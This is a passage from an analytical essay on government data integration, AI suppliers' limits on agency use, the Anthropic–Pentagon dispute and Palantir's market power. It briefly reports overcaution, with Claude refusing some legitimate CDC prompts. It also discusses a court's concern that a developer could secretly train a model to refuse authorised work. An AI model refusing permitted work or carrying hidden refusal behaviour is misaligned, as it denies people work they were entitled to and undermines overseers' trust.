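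Palantir makes a related argument, that its customers control their own data. *As Palantir's Role in Government Grows* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes a 2020 post in which the company called itself "a data processor, not a data controller". In European data-protection law, the source of these terms, the controller decides why and how to use the data and the processor follows its instructions. The Center replies that Palantir has also endorsed United Nations principles under which companies must look for and reduce the harm their products do, whoever gives the orders. Even in European law, a processor must tell the controller if it believes an instruction is illegal.

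The agency should bear most of the responsibility, because it chooses the targets and makes the arrests. Palantir remains responsible for what it builds and for continuing the work after credible reports of abuse. A supplier may also be able to impose limits on the agency, depending on its contract and bargaining power.

Palantir's argument about audit logs is stronger. In 1975 a clerk could read a neighbour's paper file without leaving a trace, and a thief could photocopy it. With logs and access permissions, a well-run joined system could protect people better than a dozen badly run separate ones. EFF answers that authoritarian governments have kept careful records of their own abuses, and that logs help only if someone uses them to detect harm and change what happens. Data can also be shared outside the platform. Federal officials told the states that the January Medicaid file had gone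 to Palantir over a Microsoft Teams chat, where the platform's log presumably couldn't record it.

### Which safeguards answer which premise

Purpose limitation, the rule that agencies may not freely reuse data they collected for something else, addresses the promise to patients. A law that restricted Medicaid data to running Medicaid would settle the dispute over health addresses and still allow checks for Medicaid fraud. Only Congress could make such a rule secure, because the 1952 statute requires the opposite. The rule would also stop officials from using the data to find a kidnapped child unless it made an exception for emergencies. The German court's approach, which makes new uses depend on how serious the danger is, is harder to write into law but handles emergencies better.

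Requiring a warrant restores some of the effort that searching records took when they had practical obscurity. The requirement works well for the protest search, where a judge could ask what crime the police are investigating and why they need the names of everyone in the square. It would make most fraud detection impossible, since the software has to compare millions of claims before anyone is a suspect. To get addresses from health records, ICE would have to justify its interest in each person individually. That would be a big change for the agency, which makes many arrests on warrants signed by its own officials.

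Independent audits help when good rules exist but nobody checks that officials follow them. The IRS estimated that, for fewer than 5% of the people whose addresses it disclosed, ICE's request had included an incomplete or insufficient address. If the true figure was 4%, an auditor who checked 100 disclosures at random would have had a 98% chance of finding at least one such case (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98). The IRS made the disclosures in summer 2025 and reported the problem to the courts the following February. An outside auditor with access to the files could have found it within days. However, an auditor could do nothing about a harmful use that the law allows.

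Notice and correction limit the power that Solove describes, because people can see the file and contest it. They work best for benefits, where an agency can usually wait for a reply. But a letter is not enough if the agency treats a failure to reply as proof of guilt. The Washington Times (2026) reports that a quarter of the voters whom SAVE flagged in Travis County, Texas, had already proved their citizenship. It also reports that Sooknanan cited evidence that officials had cancelled some valid voters' registrations after those voters didn't respond to queries. An agency should have to check its own records before it asks anyone for proof.

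ICE could reasonably delay notice until after an arrest, since earlier notice would let a person flee, but people could still have a way to correct their status or address beforehand. Correction does little for protesters, who usually object to the agency having accurate records about them. They need a rule against compiling a list of protesters, and someone outside the agency who can check that officials obey it.

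## Whether a supplier can limit how an agency uses its system

Even when the law allows a search, the software's supplier may be able to prevent it. The supplier can refuse to sell, or it can put a limit in the contract, such as a ban on using its model to track Americans. It can also build a technical restriction into the product, such as a filter that blocks such requests.

An agency can break a contract term without the supplier finding out. A filter works without monitoring, but it can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude, refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. Refusing to sell also needs no monitoring, but the agency can buy from another supplier.

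### What the supplier can see

A developer can usually read the logs of a model it runs on its own servers, but it may see nothing when the model runs on a classified network. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that once Anthropic hands its model to the Defense Department or one of its contractors, the company cannot read the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. To change how the model behaves, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before they use it. Lin therefore called Anthropic's ban on certain uses "a purely contractual limit".

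If an analyst fed Americans' phone records into Claude, Anthropic would learn of it only from a whistleblower, a journalist or the contractor. Anthropic could test its own copy of the model to check that it refused such requests, but could not tell whether the analyst had found a way around the refusals.

OpenAI keeps more control under its Pentagon agreement. It runs the model in the cloud with its own filters, and employees with security clearances help oversee the system. But the filters can check only what reaches the model, which may not show where the data came from or what the agency does with the answer.

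### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement.

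That autumn the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. The Pentagon was pressing four leading developers for the same terms, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply-chain risk", which would exclude it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive refused publicly on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated the company as a danger and the other its product as essential.

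The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. One of them defines the risk as an adversary sabotaging or subverting a national security system. Amodei said the government had never before applied the label to an American company. On 4 March Emil Michael, the official whose memo had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

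Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, one for each law. In San Francisco, Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, had not let it respond beforehand and had misused the supply-chain law. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and was basing its case on a lack of trust in Anthropic. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

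The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to prevent it from doing authorised work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

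The fear has some basis, because testers could fail to notice that a developer had trained its model to refuse in rare circumstances. But any developer could do this. The Pentagon had also given Anthropic a top-secret clearance while the two restrictions were in force, and in April news outlets reported that the NSA was starting to use the company's Mythos model. Lin's account seems to fit these facts better.

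For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. Lin's ruling stops the wider boycott and the orders that most of the agencies she examined had issued to carry out Trump's ban. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that companies otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take it up, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

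After refusing, Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and more than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. Other developers knew about this when the White House later asked to review their models.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a Pentagon agreement on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline, according to The Intercept (2026). OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains some of the terms, including language that the company added on 2 March.

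The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". The models may not direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. An addition to the agreement in March prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement.

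These terms permit more than Anthropic's did. If the department stopped requiring human control of a weapon, the ban might no longer cover it. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, but in the published clauses only the directive on autonomous weapons is dated. Lawfare argues that defining the limits by law leaves the Pentagon to interpret them, and that outsiders cannot assess OpenAI's assurance without the full contract.

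Laperruque (2026) explains in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* that much depends on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" in the March addition. When the government buys data in bulk, it generally treats any records about Americans as incidental. US Special Operations Command once bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of them were American, the military got the movements of 980,000 Americans, but on this view it did not intend to track any of them. The government has also long maintained that "surveillance" means collecting data, so searching data it already has might not count as surveillance.

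OpenAI's control of the technology may restrict the Pentagon more than the wording of its contract does. Tillipman (2026), a specialist in government procurement, argues that OpenAI's cloud-only system could impose tighter practical limits than the contract terms Anthropic wanted. A company that runs the filters can interrupt a military operation much more easily than one that has handed over a finished model, so OpenAI's arrangement should have worried officials more if they mainly feared that a model would fail during an operation. They may have accepted it because its limits follow the law, or because OpenAI had not criticised them in public.

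### Palantir's position

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, is "totally in favor" of limits on how domestic agencies use AI and suggests that technology companies agree on them jointly, according to *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was 'never a sense'* (Mathews, 2026). But he thinks the Defense Department should have "wide license", because China, Russia and Iran will build such systems anyway. He also said the department had no plans to use these products on Americans.

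If that is true, Anthropic's ban on domestic surveillance would have had little effect on the Pentagon, and the quarrel was mostly about whether a company may set such a ban. Karp's line is also hard to draw in practice. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, and The Intercept (2025) recalled that documents Edward Snowden leaked showed Palantir's software had helped the agency spy around the world. ICE is a domestic agency, and Karp has not said which of its uses of Palantir's software he would rule out. If companies agreed on a list of forbidden customers or uses, that could also look like a group boycott under antitrust law.

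### Who should decide what is allowed

The first argument for leaving the decision to the government is that it is accountable to voters. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the military faces operational uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. The Pentagon's best example comes from a December 2025 meeting where, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. This is a problem because an officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company to respond.

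Albergotti (2026), in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, compares Anthropic with a fighter jet maker that warns that the plane becomes unreliable above a certain force but doesn't demand a guarantee that no pilot will exceed it. The comparison works fairly well for autonomous weapons, because Anthropic's main objection was that Claude was not reliable enough. It doesn't work for mass surveillance, because Anthropic was also worried about what would happen if the model worked well.

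Anthropic's argument rests on gaps in the law. Amodei wrote that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can turn them into a picture of anyone's life. A company that refuses to help can protect people until Congress acts. Like any seller, it is also free to turn down work. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, so its refusal did not stop the military from doing anything. Cutting off a system during an operation would be far more serious, and the government could reasonably insist on a contract that forbids it, though Anthropic could not have cut off a deployed model anyway. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei denied wanting any role in operational decisions.

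Both arguments look weaker in a case where an agency buys a year of location records for two million phones and uses a model to work out where each owner sleeps, works and worships. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Fortune (2026) that US law restricts neither the purchase nor the analysis, even though the result may amount to mass surveillance.

The argument from democracy is weaker here than it seems, because Congress has neither banned such profiling nor debated and approved it. Laperruque adds that no independent court has ruled on these purchases, and that the government has never published why it thinks they comply with the Fourth Amendment. In practice, the agency's own lawyers have decided that the project is lawful.

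The supplier's limits would not reliably stop the project either. Anthropic's terms would forbid it, but the company wouldn't know about it on a government network. OpenAI's March addition seems to forbid it too, unless the agency says it is looking for foreign spies and that the Americans are incidental. OpenAI's filters might catch a request to list everyone who visits a certain mosque, but they would probably miss the project if ordinary software found the addresses first and the model only wrote the summaries. If every leading developer refused to sell, the agency could run an open model on its own computers.

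A refusal can therefore delay such a project and draw attention to it, but it can't replace a law that requires a warrant for bought location data. Companies should still be free to refuse, and agencies should be free to buy elsewhere. The argument for elected control doesn't require punishing a company that refuses, because the government can already get what it wants from another supplier.

### When another company sits in between

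Agencies often get a model through a data-integration firm, which makes the developer's limits harder to enforce. Palantir was the Pentagon's main channel for using Claude. Anthropic's usage policy applied to the partners that had agreed to it, so the Pentagon was bound only if its contract with Palantir, or another agreement, repeated the terms. If an officer broke the terms, Anthropic might have to complain to Palantir, which would have to confront an important customer on Anthropic's behalf. Albergotti reports that Palantir, on principle, doesn't try to control how the US government uses its technology.

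Palantir is also better placed to notice misuse. "It's our stack that runs the LLMs," Karp told Mathews, meaning large language models such as Claude. Palantir's audit logs could reveal misuse, although on a classified network only people with the right clearance could read them. By Albergotti's account, language models usually make up 10% to 20% of a custom Palantir application, so a model may receive only a small part of the work. A filter would treat a request to summarise one person's week as harmless, even if the software was sending the same request about two million people.

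In the one publicly known dispute about a specific operation, information reportedly passed from the developer to the agency. US forces reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Afterwards, according to Albergotti, a Palantir executive took an Anthropic official's remarks as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic calls this account false. *The Cost of Conscience*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that nobody has confirmed what the two companies discussed. Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to the use.

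The firm in the middle can also replace the developer. In March Karp said that Palantir's products would probably work with other language models in future, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026). If one developer withdrew, the agency would keep its joined records and search tools, and another model could write the summaries. A developer could ask the firm to include its limits in the agency's contract and let an auditor with a security clearance check the logs. But a firm that prefers not to control its customers has little reason to agree, particularly if a rival developer will supply a model without those conditions.

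## Market power of data-integration firms in government

A data-integration firm can replace one developer's model with another's, but an agency may find it much harder to replace the firm. If switching is difficult enough, the firm can raise its price or let its service get worse, and it has less reason to accept the limits and audits that an agency or developer might want.

### Size, market power, dependence and monopoly

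Palantir's revenue nearly doubled in a year to $2.31 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its sales to American companies overtook those to the US government for the first time, according to *Palantir's US commercial revenue tops government for the first time* (Dina, 2026). US government revenue was therefore less than half the total, or under $1.16 billion, compared with $486 million out of $1.18 billion a year earlier (Benzinga, 2025). These figures measure Palantir's size but don't show that agencies are unable to switch suppliers, because agencies may be buying more because they like the product.

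Market power is a seller's ability to keep prices high or quality low without losing its customers. A small company can have it. A two-person firm could probably double its fee if it had written the only program that can read a county's land records. A national supermarket chain may have very little market power in a town with three other supermarkets.

A customer depends on a supplier if it can't manage without that supplier at short notice. Dependence often gives the supplier market power but is also a risk in itself, because the supplier could go bankrupt, suffer a cyberattack or come under pressure from a foreign government. British MPs were describing this sort of risk when they called Palantir's growing presence in the public sector "an unacceptable point of weakness", a phrase quoted by the campaign group Good Law Project.

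Under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, a company breaks American law if it has monopoly power and won or kept that power by shutting out rivals rather than by selling a better product. A court would first have to define the market, because Palantir's share of software for locating people to deport may be very high, while its share of all government data software is probably small. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that Kodak could have monopoly power over repairs for customers who already owned its photocopiers, even though it faced plenty of competition in selling them. An agency that has built its work around Palantir's software is in a similar position to those customers, but later courts have been less sympathetic to buyers who knew the terms when they signed. No court or antitrust authority is publicly known to have found that Palantir holds an unlawful monopoly.

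### Where switching costs come from

Much of the cost of changing data-integration suppliers comes from redoing the mappings between databases. Suppose engineers at a hospital spent eight months finding differences between its systems, such as that "discharged" means leaving the ward in one and leaving the building in another. A new supplier can reuse those findings if the hospital holds them in a form that other software can read. Otherwise, the supplier has to repeat the work.

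Applications built on the platform make it harder to switch vendors. At a parliamentary hearing in June 2026, Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer of NHS Greater Manchester, compared the English health service's Palantir platform to a bank vault (Health and Social Care Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). A hospital can build things in the vault with the bank's tools, but if it moves to another bank, it leaves some of those tools behind. A screen for planning operations might contain hardly any of Palantir's code and still rely on Palantir's software whenever it fetches a list of patients.

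Nurses and analysts who know the old system work more slowly while they learn a new one. A new system that handles medical or classified records also needs security approval before anyone can use it. Approval can take months, and the present supplier already has it.

Palantir often places its own engineers with a customer. These engineers can fix a fault the same afternoon, but if only they understand how the nightly update works, the agency can't easily do without them. Hennessy told the MPs that the NHS relies too much on its suppliers' skills partly because it has failed to develop its own staff.

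Any system that people have adapted to their work is expensive to replace, even one the agency built itself, so suppliers don't cause all of these costs.

### A worked example

An agency pays its current supplier $50 million a year. A rival offers the same service for $40 million a year, but switching would cost a one-time $35 million.

| | Three years | Five years |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | $150 million | $250 million |
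| Move | $155 million | $235 million |
| Cheaper choice | Stay, by $5 million | Move, by $15 million |

If switching vendors would cost an agency $35 million and save it $10 million a year, the agency would break even after three and a half years. It would stay with its current vendor if it plans three years ahead, but switch if it plans five years ahead.

The current supplier can make the same calculation. Moving to the rival costs $155 million over three years, so the current supplier can charge up to about $51.7 million a year (155 ÷ 3) before the agency would save money by leaving. That is 29% more than the rival's price for the same service. Over five years the limit falls to $47 million a year (235 ÷ 5), so the supplier might cut its price to keep an agency that plans that far ahead. The agency would then save money because of the rival's offer, even without switching.

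The example assumes that the two services are equally good and that the rival is certain to deliver, but officials may fear blame for a failed move more than they value a saving. It also assumes that the rival won't raise its price once the agency depends on it, and that the agency never has to pay both suppliers at once. A year of overlap would add $50 million to the cost of moving, and the agency would then stay with its current supplier even over five years. Switching costs also tend to rise as staff build more on the platform.

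### How Palantir won its American contracts

On 31 July 2025 the U.S. Army (2025) announced an agreement that merged 75 contracts for Palantir's products into one. The Army and other parts of the Defense Department can use it for up to ten years to buy as much as $10 billion of software and services, with volume discounts. The $10 billion is a ceiling that the government has not committed to spending, though news reports often described the agreement as a $10 billion contract. The trade database Federal Compass lists $414.1 million in orders, about 4% of the ceiling.

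According to the Department of War's award notice, the Army invited bids online and received one. A single bid is unsurprising, because the agreement replaced contracts that Palantir already held directly or through other companies, and a rival could hardly bid to supply Palantir's software. Any competition had therefore happened years earlier. New customers can also join the agreement without competition. In one order, officials bought a trial of the software for a defence agency's finance work from Palantir alone because they believed only one company could provide what they needed, according to HigherGov, a contracts database.

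Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025) reported that the Army had cancelled plans for a separate $10 billion software contract four months before its deal with Palantir. The timing doesn't prove that the deal replaced the contract. Nextgov's *The Army’s giant data deal with Palantir is a harbinger* (2025) reported that the Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the aim was to reduce costs and the deal would be "one of many" of its kind.

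Maven Smart System, which combines data from military sensors and helps to identify targets, is probably harder to replace. The Pentagon signed a contract for it worth up to $480 million in May 2024, again after receiving a single bid, and raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion a year later. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a programme of record, which gives it a regular place in the long-term budget. He wrote that this would provide "stable funding" for developing Maven and using it across the military (DefenseScoop, 2026). *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (DefenseScoop, 2026) called the end-of-September deadline ambitious. There appears to be no announcement confirming that the Pentagon met it. The Pentagon can still cancel a programme of record or change its supplier, but by then many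 commands will have trained their staff on Maven and connected their systems to it.

Palantir's homeland security contracts have involved little competition. ICE gave the company about $30 million in April 2025 to build ImmigrationOS without inviting other bids. In February 2026, WIRED reported that the Department of Homeland Security had signed a purchasing agreement worth up to $1 billion that lets agencies such as ICE order from Palantir without a new competition each time.

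Palantir has won much of its recent American government business without a rival bid. Agencies may be locked in, or they may have tried the software and wanted more of it. Lock-in would be the more likely explanation if Palantir charged long-standing customers much more than new ones for the same work, but agencies don't publish the figures needed to compare these prices.

### The NHS platform and its break clause

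England provides better evidence because its health service held an open tender and later had a chance to leave the contract. The NHS Federated Data Platform connects records that hospitals keep in separate systems, such as waiting lists and operating theatre schedules. In November 2023, NHS England awarded the contract, worth up to £330 million over seven years, to a group of companies led by Palantir. According to NHS England's *Contract explainer*, many assessors chose the supplier using set criteria.

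Palantir had a head start because it had worked for the NHS since the pandemic, under a contract that initially cost £1. At the June hearing, the MP Ben Coleman accused the company of bidding low to win public contracts and then being "locked in". Low opening bids aren't always bad for the customer. Suppliers that expect to keep a contract for years will compete hard to win it, which gives the customer some of their later profit in advance, as a lower initial price. But the officials who benefit from that price are often not the ones who have to pay the later bills.

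NHS England committed to the Federated Data Platform for only three years from March 2024, with options to extend by two years and then by one year twice. *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026) explains that the "break clause" in the public debate was just the option not to extend in March 2027.

By June 2026 the platform was live in 139 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. Altogether, 170 trusts and 35 of the regional boards that plan care had signed up. Rob Thompson, the health service's chief digital officer, took these numbers as a sign that hospitals want the platform, but they are weak evidence of demand because NHS England's planning guidance had asked trusts to adopt it by 2028–29. Officials later explained that trusts with better tools could keep them. The numbers are also a poor measure of dependence, because a trust that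 uses the platform to tidy one waiting list counts the same as one that uses it to plan every operation. Hennessy's evidence is more informative. He said that the trusts that had little technology before gain the most from the platform, and agreed that they are also the most likely to be locked in.

On 16 November 2026 the health minister James Frith told MPs that Palantir's NHS contract would run until 2029. The government will start looking for a new contract in the second half of 2027 and expects the process to take 18 months (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*). A review had concluded that changing suppliers within four months would be too disruptive, according to the Financial Times, cited in Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026).

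The NHS may have had more than four months to replace Palantir's platform. Hegarty (2026), in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract*, an article for the campaign group Foxglove, objects that Palantir must support the platform for up to 24 months after the contract ends. If so, ministers could have let the contract end in March 2027 and kept the platform running until March 2029, when the extended contract ends anyway. The last procurement took more than 15 months, so a new one that began in December 2026 might have finished around March 2028, leaving a year for the move. That would have been tight, since Thompson told MPs that such changes take one to three years. He also warned that the NHS would have to stop developing the old platform while the new one caught up.

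Extending the contract avoids that pause, but the new timetable is also tight. An 18-month process starting in July 2027 would leave about three months for the move, and one starting in October would finish after the contract ends. Ministers will probably need the support period or another extension, and by then more hospitals will have built their work around the platform.

Palantir's British head, Louis Mosley, said in March that using the break clause would "harm patient care", according to Digital Health's *Government considers use of break clause in Palantir NHS contract* (2026). He had an obvious interest in saying so, but if he was right, the NHS already depended heavily on his company after two years of the contract. The government had a legal right to leave and says it wants to avoid dependence on any one technology, yet it judged leaving impractical. This is good evidence of high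 switching costs, though it doesn't show that Palantir has used them to raise its price.

### The case that competition works

Palantir's own history shows that an outsider can enter this market. In 2016 the Army planned to pay contractors to develop a new version of its intelligence system, although Palantir thought a product it already sold would do the job. A 1994 law requires agencies to consider commercial products before they pay for custom ones. Palantir sued in June, and in October a judge ruled that the Army had not properly considered commercial products. An appeals court agreed in 2018. The Army let Palantir and the defence company Raytheon compete for part of the work, and in 2019 it chose Palantir.

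The case shows that the purchasing rules can open a closed programme to competition. It is less encouraging for a company that wants to displace Palantir today, because the 1994 law favours commercial products over custom ones and Palantir's product is already commercial. A start-up might also run out of money if it had to wait three years between a lawsuit and a contract.

Rivals such as Microsoft, Databricks and Snowflake sell software that does parts of the same job. Greater Manchester's health board assembled its own platform from several suppliers' products. Hennessy, who helps to run that platform and so is hardly neutral, said it could match anything Palantir's platform does for such a board, but he did not claim this for the daily running of a hospital. Preet Kaur Gill, then the health minister responsible, told the same hearing that before the 2023 tender officials had looked for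 British companies able to supply the whole platform and found none. Both accounts can be true, because few of the companies that can supply a component can supply the whole platform. An agency that asks for a complete package will therefore get fewer bids.

Gill said that the British government had ended other Palantir contracts, including one for Homes for Ukraine, a scheme that placed refugees with British hosts. Customers can therefore leave, at least when the system is much smaller than one that connects more than a hundred hospital trusts.

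Agencies that own their data can take it elsewhere, but not necessarily the software that uses it. The NHS can export its data at any time, and it owns the tools it paid for and the common data model, which defines terms such as "patient" and "bed" for every hospital. Palantir owns Foundry, the product those tools run on. An export of five million appointments is useful to a new supplier, but it doesn't include a working version of the screen that warns a manager about a double-booked operating theatre.

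In July 2025 an MP asked whether NHS England had stress-tested moving its data structures and dashboards to other platforms. In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2025), the minister pointed to open-source technologies such as Python, a common programming language. Any competent supplier can read Python, which helps, but someone would still have to rewrite the tools' connections to Foundry. Sir Nigel Shadbolt of the Open Data Institute advised MPs to get a guarantee that the common data model contains none of the supplier's intellectual property. The data can probably be moved to another platform, but it remains unproven that everything built on it can be moved too.

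Finally, bulk deals can lower prices. The Army says its agreement removes reseller fees and provides discounts, and a buyer with $10 billion to spend should be able to bargain. But volume discounts can also keep rivals out. Suppose a supplier offers ten tools at $10 million each, with 20% off for a customer that buys all ten. All ten cost $80 million while nine cost $90 million, so a rival couldn't win the contract for the tenth even by giving its own version away. Most discounts are more gradual, and the Army has not published its terms, so outsiders can't tell how strong the effect is.

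### What a supplier learns on the job

A supplier that works inside an agency learns things that its rivals cannot learn from a tender document. Shadbolt told MPs that Palantir, the current NHS supplier, will have gained "a huge amount of insight" into how hospitals work and which questions they most often ask of their data. Martin Wrigley, an MP, said that under the contract this know-how belongs entirely to Palantir.

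The contract forbids Palantir to use NHS data to develop new products, for example by training an AI model on it. But an engineer who spends a year in a hospital learns which records are usually wrong and which reports managers read. No contract can make her forget this, and she can use it in the next bid. If her company works for many agencies, its staff also learn how each one approves software and where its databases are incompatible with another's, even if the agencies never share records.

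ICE justified giving Palantir the ImmigrationOS work without competition by citing the urgency of the work and the company's understanding of the agency's operations after more than a decade of support. This reasoning is sensible for a single purchase, but an agency that applies it every time will never have a second supplier with the same experience.

Most of the advantage a contractor gains from experience is legitimate, since customers benefit from experienced suppliers. American purchasing rules restrict contractors that have unfair access to non-public information, but not those that have merely done the job before. No public study measures how much this experience helps in a bid. An agency can reduce the advantage by documenting its workflows and known data problems and giving the documents to every bidder. Smaller AI developers want similar access to the rules for model review that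 larger developers have already read.

### What agencies could do about it

Open formats directly reduce the largest switching cost. In the worked example, if documented mappings cut the cost of moving from $35 million to $20 million, the agency would leave even over a three-year period, and the most the present supplier could charge would fall from $51.7 million to $46.7 million. NHS England requires everyone who connects to its platform to use the common data model, and has taken steps to publish it. This is probably its best protection, but the model needs constant upkeep and doesn't cover the applications built on top.

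Exit plans are comparatively cheap. *Rewiring the state* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, names dependence on a few suppliers as a barrier to better digital services. The committee wanted a fully costed plan for leaving Palantir by the end of 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*. Doctors' Association UK's *Palantir* (2026) reports that campaigners have asked for the same work to start now instead of after the government picks a new supplier. Thompson argued that the NHS can't assess the technical risks of a move until it knows which supplier has won. That is true of the final details, but officials can already list every application, find out which ones rely on Foundry, and move one hospital's tools to another platform as a trial, which would also replace guesses about the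 cost with a figure.

The committee also wants contracts to come up for competition regularly. Shorter terms give an agency more chances to leave, but they do little if it hasn't prepared. The shortest British estimates are 15 months for procurement and another 12 for the move, so officials would have to start looking within nine months of signing a three-year contract to have a replacement running when it ends. The agency also has to keep a new supplier long enough to justify the cost of moving. If the agency in the worked example could count on the rival's price for only two years, its present supplier could charge $57.5 million. The better arrangement is a long contract that the agency can leave at set points, with preparations beginning well before each one.

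Using more than one supplier lets an agency compare prices and gives it a fallback if one supplier fails. Hospitals could choose different products that all follow the common data model. The agency would lose some volume discounts and pay for more security reviews, and somebody would have to resolve faults that suppliers blame on each other. The tradeoff seems worthwhile for a system as large as the NHS but probably not for a small agency.

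A public alternative would keep the code and the know-how in government. It would need engineers, and Hennessy said the NHS had recently lost skilled data staff to voluntary redundancy. An agency can also get locked into an in-house system if only two people understand it. But even a small public team that never builds a whole platform can maintain the mappings, check the work of the supplier's engineers and estimate the true cost of leaving.
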